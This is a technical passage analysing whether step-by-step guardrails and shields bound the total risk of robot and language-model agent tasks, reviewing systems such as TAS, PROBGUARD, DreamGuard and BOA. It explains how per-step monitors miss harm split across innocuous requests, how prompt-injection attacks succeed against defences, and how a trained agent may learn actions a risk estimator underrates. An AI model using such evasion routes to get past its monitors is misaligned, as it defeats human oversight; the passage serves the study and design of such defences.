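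After n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability at the same confidence is about 3/n. Certifying a hazard of 0.00001 per step therefore takes about 300,000 failure-free steps. Hoeffding's inequality requires 18 billion observations because it allows for the much larger random variation of events with a probability near one half.

For shifts of 1,000 steps, both tests take about 300 shifts of operation. But the step test assumes that steps are independent trials with the same probability of failure. Suppose the robot's camera overheats after 900 steps. Engineers who test 3,000 short runs of 100 steps will record 300,000 failure-free steps and never see the problem. A test of whole shifts includes the overheating, along with every other way earlier steps affect later ones. The shift test requires only that the shifts are independent of one another and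 typical of those in deployment.

Strict targets still require a lot of testing, even when whole runs are tested. Certifying that the risk over any period of operation is at most 1% takes about 300 failure-free periods of the same length. For a fleet that works 5,000 shifts a year, certifying a 1% annual risk would take 1.5 million failure-free shifts, or 300 years of operation for the whole fleet.

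The engineers also need to decide the length of the test in advance. If they had planned to tolerate one failure, they would have needed 473 shifts. Suppose they plan 299 shifts, see one failure, and extend the test to 473. A robot with a 1% risk now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing is 7.6% instead of 5%, the same problem that repeated checks cause.

### When the policy or the environment changes

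A test of whole runs applies only to the policy that the engineers tested. If a retrained policy makes a different choice once in 100,000 decisions, the risk of a 1,000-step shift can rise by a percentage point, by the same argument as for logged data. Ordinary retraining changes far more decisions than that, so the engineers have to repeat the test. A sound run-level shield is more robust to retraining because its bound holds for every policy that acts through it. With a learned risk estimator, however, further training may teach the agent to find actions whose risk the estimator underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems.

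Changes in the environment affect shields too. Suppose a new delivery schedule raises the probability that the lift leads to the crowded aisle from 50% to 60%. The robot that assigned 19% to the crowded aisle and 0.25% to the empty one can now have a total risk of 11.5%, above its limit of 10%. The interval from 48% to 52% was correct when the engineers calculated it, but it covered only sampling error. More data from the old schedule would have narrowed it and left less room for change. Engineers can widen the interval to allow for change, but if it included 60%, the shield would reject the lift.

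Brorholt and colleagues assume a static environment. If the environment changes, continued learning may not help quickly, because an estimator that pools all its data adjusts slowly. After 4,600 rides at 50% and 460 at 60%, the pooled estimate is still only about 51%. To adjust faster, the engineers would have to discard or discount old data, which widens the intervals again.

The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues can handle data whose distribution changes over time, because each theory can describe how the world changes as well as its current state. But one of the theories must describe the actual change correctly from the start. If the delivery schedule changes and no theory includes that change, the true theory has no weight and the guarantee no longer applies.

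## Do step-by-step checks on language-model agents bound the harm of a whole task?

A language-model agent works by writing instructions that other software carries out. For example, if the model writes an instruction to open a file, the software opens it and adds the contents to the conversation, and the model writes its next instruction. A guardrail checks each proposed action before the software carries it out, much as a shield does for a robot. Some guardrails apply fixed rules, such as a list of permitted tools, while others use a second model to estimate how dangerous the action is.

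The product formula also applies to these agents, because it doesn't require a model of the environment. If the probability that a harmful action gets past the guardrail is at most 0.1% at every step, whatever happened before, the risk over a 50-step task is at most 4.9%.

It is hard to show that the 0.1% limit holds. Shields compute risk from transition probabilities, which nobody has for an agent that browses the web and edits files. The agent's state includes the whole conversation, so states rarely repeat and engineers can't estimate the probabilities by counting transitions. Another model supplies the risk score instead, and a score of 0.1 need not mean that one in ten such actions causes harm. Engineers can measure how often a guardrail misses harmful actions on a benchmark, but that gives an average, as in limit (c). The product formula requires a limit that holds after every history,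 including the ones an attacker will seek out because the guardrail does worst on them.

Language-model agents have an advantage over cars because they can usually stop, and stopping is often harmless. They therefore seldom reach a state where harm is unavoidable.

### Harm that no single step shows

A harmful outcome can be spread over steps that each look harmless. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, consider attackers who divide a harmful objective among individually plausible requests, so that the objective is apparent only from the whole conversation. If a scorer evaluates each step separately and assigns it a cost of zero, the total is also zero, so a budget for the whole task works no better than a limit on each step.

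The cost therefore has to depend on the history. In Dai and colleagues' proposed defence, a trained encoder compresses the conversation so far into a short internal signal, which the agent's model receives before it writes the next action. Attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time, compared with roughly 20% to 34% against the strongest competing defence. These rates were measured on particular attacks and do not bound how often a new attack could succeed.

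### A shared budget for tail risk

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the budget methods of constrained reinforcement learning. Its system, TAS, gives the whole task a single budget and checks each action against what remains. The state consists of the user's request, everything the agent has observed so far, and the accumulated cost.

TAS calculates each step's cost by combining a score from a set of rules with a language model's score of the step in the context of the task. The rules first give the action a base score between 0.5 and 12 according to its apparent danger. They then multiply this by factors for irreversible operations, outside recipients and personal data, and add a penalty for tools with risky names. Under these rules, a routine read scores 0.4, while an irreversible action at the highest level with an outside target scores at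 least 47.5.

Before executing an action, TAS draws 200 possible outputs for it from the agent's model and calculates the cost of each. It then takes a weighted average of the 11 highest costs, giving more weight to higher ones. Pan and colleagues call this a spectral risk measure, but at their settings the largest weight is only 5% above the smallest, so the result is nearly the same as the CVaR over the worst twentieth of outcomes.

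The budget is 20. TAS compares the action's tail score with the budget minus the costs so far:

- If the score is below the remaining budget, the action goes ahead.
- If the two are equal, the action goes ahead and the task then ends.
- If the score is higher, TAS rejects the action, returns to the previous state and tries a different one. After a set number of failed retries, for example three, it gives a fixed safe response and ends the task.

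This resembles the remaining-budget check for a hard budget, with an added forecast of how much the next step will use. Pan and colleagues chose the budget of 20 by comparing safety and usefulness at several budgets, so it does not correspond to a stated amount of harm. It also limits long tasks, since by the rules alone fifty routine reads would use it up.

### What the budget leaves out

The stated aim of TAS is to keep the tail measure of the task's total cost within the budget. Pan and colleagues do not prove that their step-by-step rule does this, and a short calculation shows that it does not.

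Suppose each step causes 1 unit of harm with probability 0.01 and none otherwise, independently of the other steps. Let the budget be 0.11, and let CVaR be the average harm over the worst tenth of outcomes. Each step has a CVaR of 0.1, which is within the budget, so the first step passes. If it causes no harm, TAS deducts nothing, and the second step is checked against the full budget. Every step passes in this way until one causes harm.

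After that, the remaining budget is −0.89. No action can pass, since even a harmless one scores 0, so TAS ends the task once the retries fail. The total cost therefore never exceeds 1, but over ten steps it reaches 1 with probability 9.6%. Its CVaR over the worst tenth of runs is about 0.96, almost nine times the budget. Using the paper's increasing weights instead of plain CVaR gives the same figure to two decimal places.

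The calculation assumes that TAS has the exact tail score. Sampling errors would make it reject some of these steps, but the rule would still be flawed because it deducts the cost that occurred without accounting for the risk the agent took.

The same thing can happen at the paper's settings. A step with a 2% chance of costing 40, and no cost otherwise, has a tail score of about 16 and passes. A task with ten such steps has an 18% chance of incurring a cost twice the budget.

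The rule instead guarantees that the total cost exceeds the budget by no more than the cost of the last step, because an action goes ahead only if the costs so far are within the budget. If every step has a small cost, this is nearly a hard budget. TAS therefore limits an accumulation of small costs well, but it gives weak protection against rare large ones, which are the reason for measuring tail risk.

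Deducting each step's CVaR from the budget would fix this. By the argument for history-dependent CVaR limits, the CVaR of the total would then stay within twice the budget. But the agent would use up its budget on risks that never materialise. In the example with a budget of 0.11, it would have to stop after one step, and ten steps would need a budget of 1. The probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues wastes less of the budget, but it requires the transition probabilities.

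### How TAS performs

Pan and colleagues tested TAS on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on tool-using agents. In a direct attack, the malicious instruction is in the user's request, while in an indirect attack it is in material the agent reads during the task. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Direct, no defence | Direct, TAS | Indirect, no defence | Indirect, TAS |
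|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 87.75 | 43.50 | 45.50 | 13.95 |
| Qwen2-72B | 94.50 | 48.35 | 23.75 | 17.05 |
| GPT-4o | 55.50 | 40.35 | 62.00 | 45.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.80 | 48.40 | 63.15 | 42.25 |

TAS reduced attack success in every case, and the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. It needed 2.34 times as much computation, mostly for sampling. But lowering the success rate of each attack does not bound the cumulative risk. Even at the lowest success rate in the table, 13.95%, ten independent attacks would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

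The budget clearly matters, because without it direct attacks on Llama3-70B succeeded 87.75% of the time, the same rate as with no defence. When Pan and colleagues removed the increasing weights, direct attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 67.50% of the time instead of 40.35%. It is hard to see how this change alone could have had such a large effect, since equal weights would lower a tail score by at most about 2.5%.

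The estimates are weakest for very rare outcomes. A sample of 200 misses a one-in-a-thousand outcome about 82% of the time. Scorer errors also matter, though random ones largely average out over 200 samples. When Pan and colleagues altered 10% of the scores at random, attack success rose by less than half a percentage point. Averaging does not correct a scorer that always underrates a certain kind of action.

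### Learning a model of the agent's behaviour

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, try to supply the missing transition probabilities. For each kind of task, an expert chooses a few yes-or-no statements, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The system counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another and uses these counts to estimate the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards. The monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ.

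Such a threshold can bound the risk of a whole run if the monitor intervenes by halting the agent. Suppose the estimated probabilities are exact and halting is harmless. If the agent's risk at the start is above 1 − θ, the monitor halts it immediately. Otherwise, its risk would be at most 1 − θ even without a monitor, and halting some runs can only prevent failures. Unlike the δ-shield's risk figure, this estimate is based on what the agent would actually do.

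The argument fails if the monitor warns the agent and lets it continue. The warning changes the agent's behaviour, and the recorded runs no longer describe it. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both responses on simulated household tasks:

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
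| halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At θ = 0.9, a halting monitor with exact probabilities would keep the risk within 10%. The measured rate was 2.6% with halting and 14.07% with warnings. Warnings preserved far more of the agent's usefulness but did not keep the risk within 10%.

The halting results are consistent with the argument but do not establish a guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per task. For household tasks, their theory requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs to estimate the probability of staying safe to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. An error of that size would equal the entire risk permitted at θ = 0.9. The theory also assumes that the chosen statements capture everything relevant to the agent's future behaviour. Halting can also be unsafe, for example when the agent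 stops while the stove is on.

### A guarantee against false alarms

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the expert's statements with a learned summary of the conversation. A small recurrent network updates this fixed-size summary after each step and predicts how the next action will change it. From that prediction, the system calculates one score for immediate danger and another for danger building up over the task. It blocks an action if the first score is too high, and pauses the agent if a combination of the two scores is too high.

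The researchers calibrate the thresholds on runs known to be safe. They record each run's highest score at any step and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of safe runs would exceed it. Because this uses the highest score, the limit on false alarms applies to the whole run and does not grow with the number of steps. The limit holds for new runs that resemble the recorded ones.

This guarantee applies to whole runs, but it limits only unnecessary interventions, not the number of harmful runs the guardrail misses. A designer could apply the same method to harmful runs by recording the highest score in each run before the harm occurs, then choosing a threshold that all but, say, 5% of those runs would reach. The resulting limit on missed runs would hold only as long as future attacks resembled the recorded ones, and attackers have every reason to change their methods.

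Even the false-alarm rate differed greatly between benchmarks. On SafetyDrift, which supplied the training and calibration data, DreamGuard raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs and intervened in 96.3% of unsafe ones. On AgentDojo, with the same thresholds, the figures were 29.4% and 76.9%. The SafetyDrift results appear to rest on very few runs, since 3.7% is one in 27. If DreamGuard missed one unsafe run in 27, its true miss rate could be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence.

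Lin, Yu and colleagues also ran the guardrail alongside a working agent on 100 simulated cases. The share of unsafe cases handled safely rose from 18.75% to 72.92%, but 13 of the 48 were still not handled safely. The share of ordinary cases completed fell from 94.23% to 90.38%.

### When to intervene

A guardrail that watches the whole task also has to decide when to act. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this decision on 1,139 simulated tasks that develop towards harm. It marks the turn when the first sign of risk appears and the turn when continuing would cause irreversible harm. Sixteen language models read the tasks turn by turn and could interrupt at any point.

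GPT-4o, the best of the models, interrupted between the two marks and named the right kind of risk in 40.74% of cases. It interrupted before the first sign of risk in another 31.08%. On average, the models interrupted that early in 46.61% of cases. Interruptions that came too late made up less than 1%, though this figure may leave out tasks that a model never interrupted.

The low rate of late interruptions may not last in practical use. Early interruptions do not break a safety limit, but they can make a monitor useless. For example, a monitor that stopped every task at the first turn would never be late, but the agent would get no work done. Engineers would loosen an overcautious monitor until the agent could do its work, and late interruptions might then become more common.

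Sun and colleagues also found that many models were reacting to alarming words. With neutral wording, the open-weight models largely lost their ability to anticipate harm, while the leading closed models kept more of it. A score that depends on wording can't serve as a hazard estimate, because describing the same action differently would change its estimated probability of harm.

### Failures too rare to appear in tests

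Most tests run an agent once or a few times on each task. Suppose a task has a one in a thousand chance of ending in harm. Five test runs will all end without harm 99.5% of the time. If users give the agent 10,000 such tasks, the expected number of harmful outcomes is ten, and at least one is almost certain.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, propose searching for unsafe outcomes instead of waiting for them to occur. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it might write next, so its possible runs form a tree. Their program, BOA, explores many branches of this tree, focusing on those that seem likely to become unsafe, and carries out the tool calls in a test environment. A language model then judges whether each run is safe. The safety score is the share of probability held by runs judged safe, counting only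 runs whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

Of four models tested on 72 prompts, the two best, Qwen2.5 32B and Llama-3.1 70B, had average scores of 0.53 and 0.52. The prompts come from a safety benchmark, so these scores don't estimate everyday risk. On prompts where all four models had behaved safely in a single test run, with the most likely text chosen at each point, Llama-3.1 70B averaged only 0.88, so the single run had missed a substantial amount of unsafe behaviour.

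The score becomes a bound only if the designer also knows how much probability lies above the floor. Call this m and the safety score S. The runs above the floor contribute m(1 − S) to the risk, and those below it could add anything up to 1 − m, so the risk on that prompt is at most

m(1 − S) + (1 − m) = 1 − mS.

With a perfect score and m = 0.6, the risk could still be as high as 40%. This limitation is serious for long runs, because each exact sequence of words is very unlikely and many may fall below the floor. The search is also limited to ten minutes per prompt, and BOA fills in unfinished branches with a few sampled continuations. The score is therefore an estimate that also depends on the judge.

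Searching the possible runs from one prompt thoroughly doesn't show what happens on another prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 leads to harm half the time and the rest never do. A test set of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 90% chance of containing no dangerous prompts, so even a search of every possible run would usually find no harm. Among a million prompts from users, about a hundred would be dangerous, and about fifty would end in harm.
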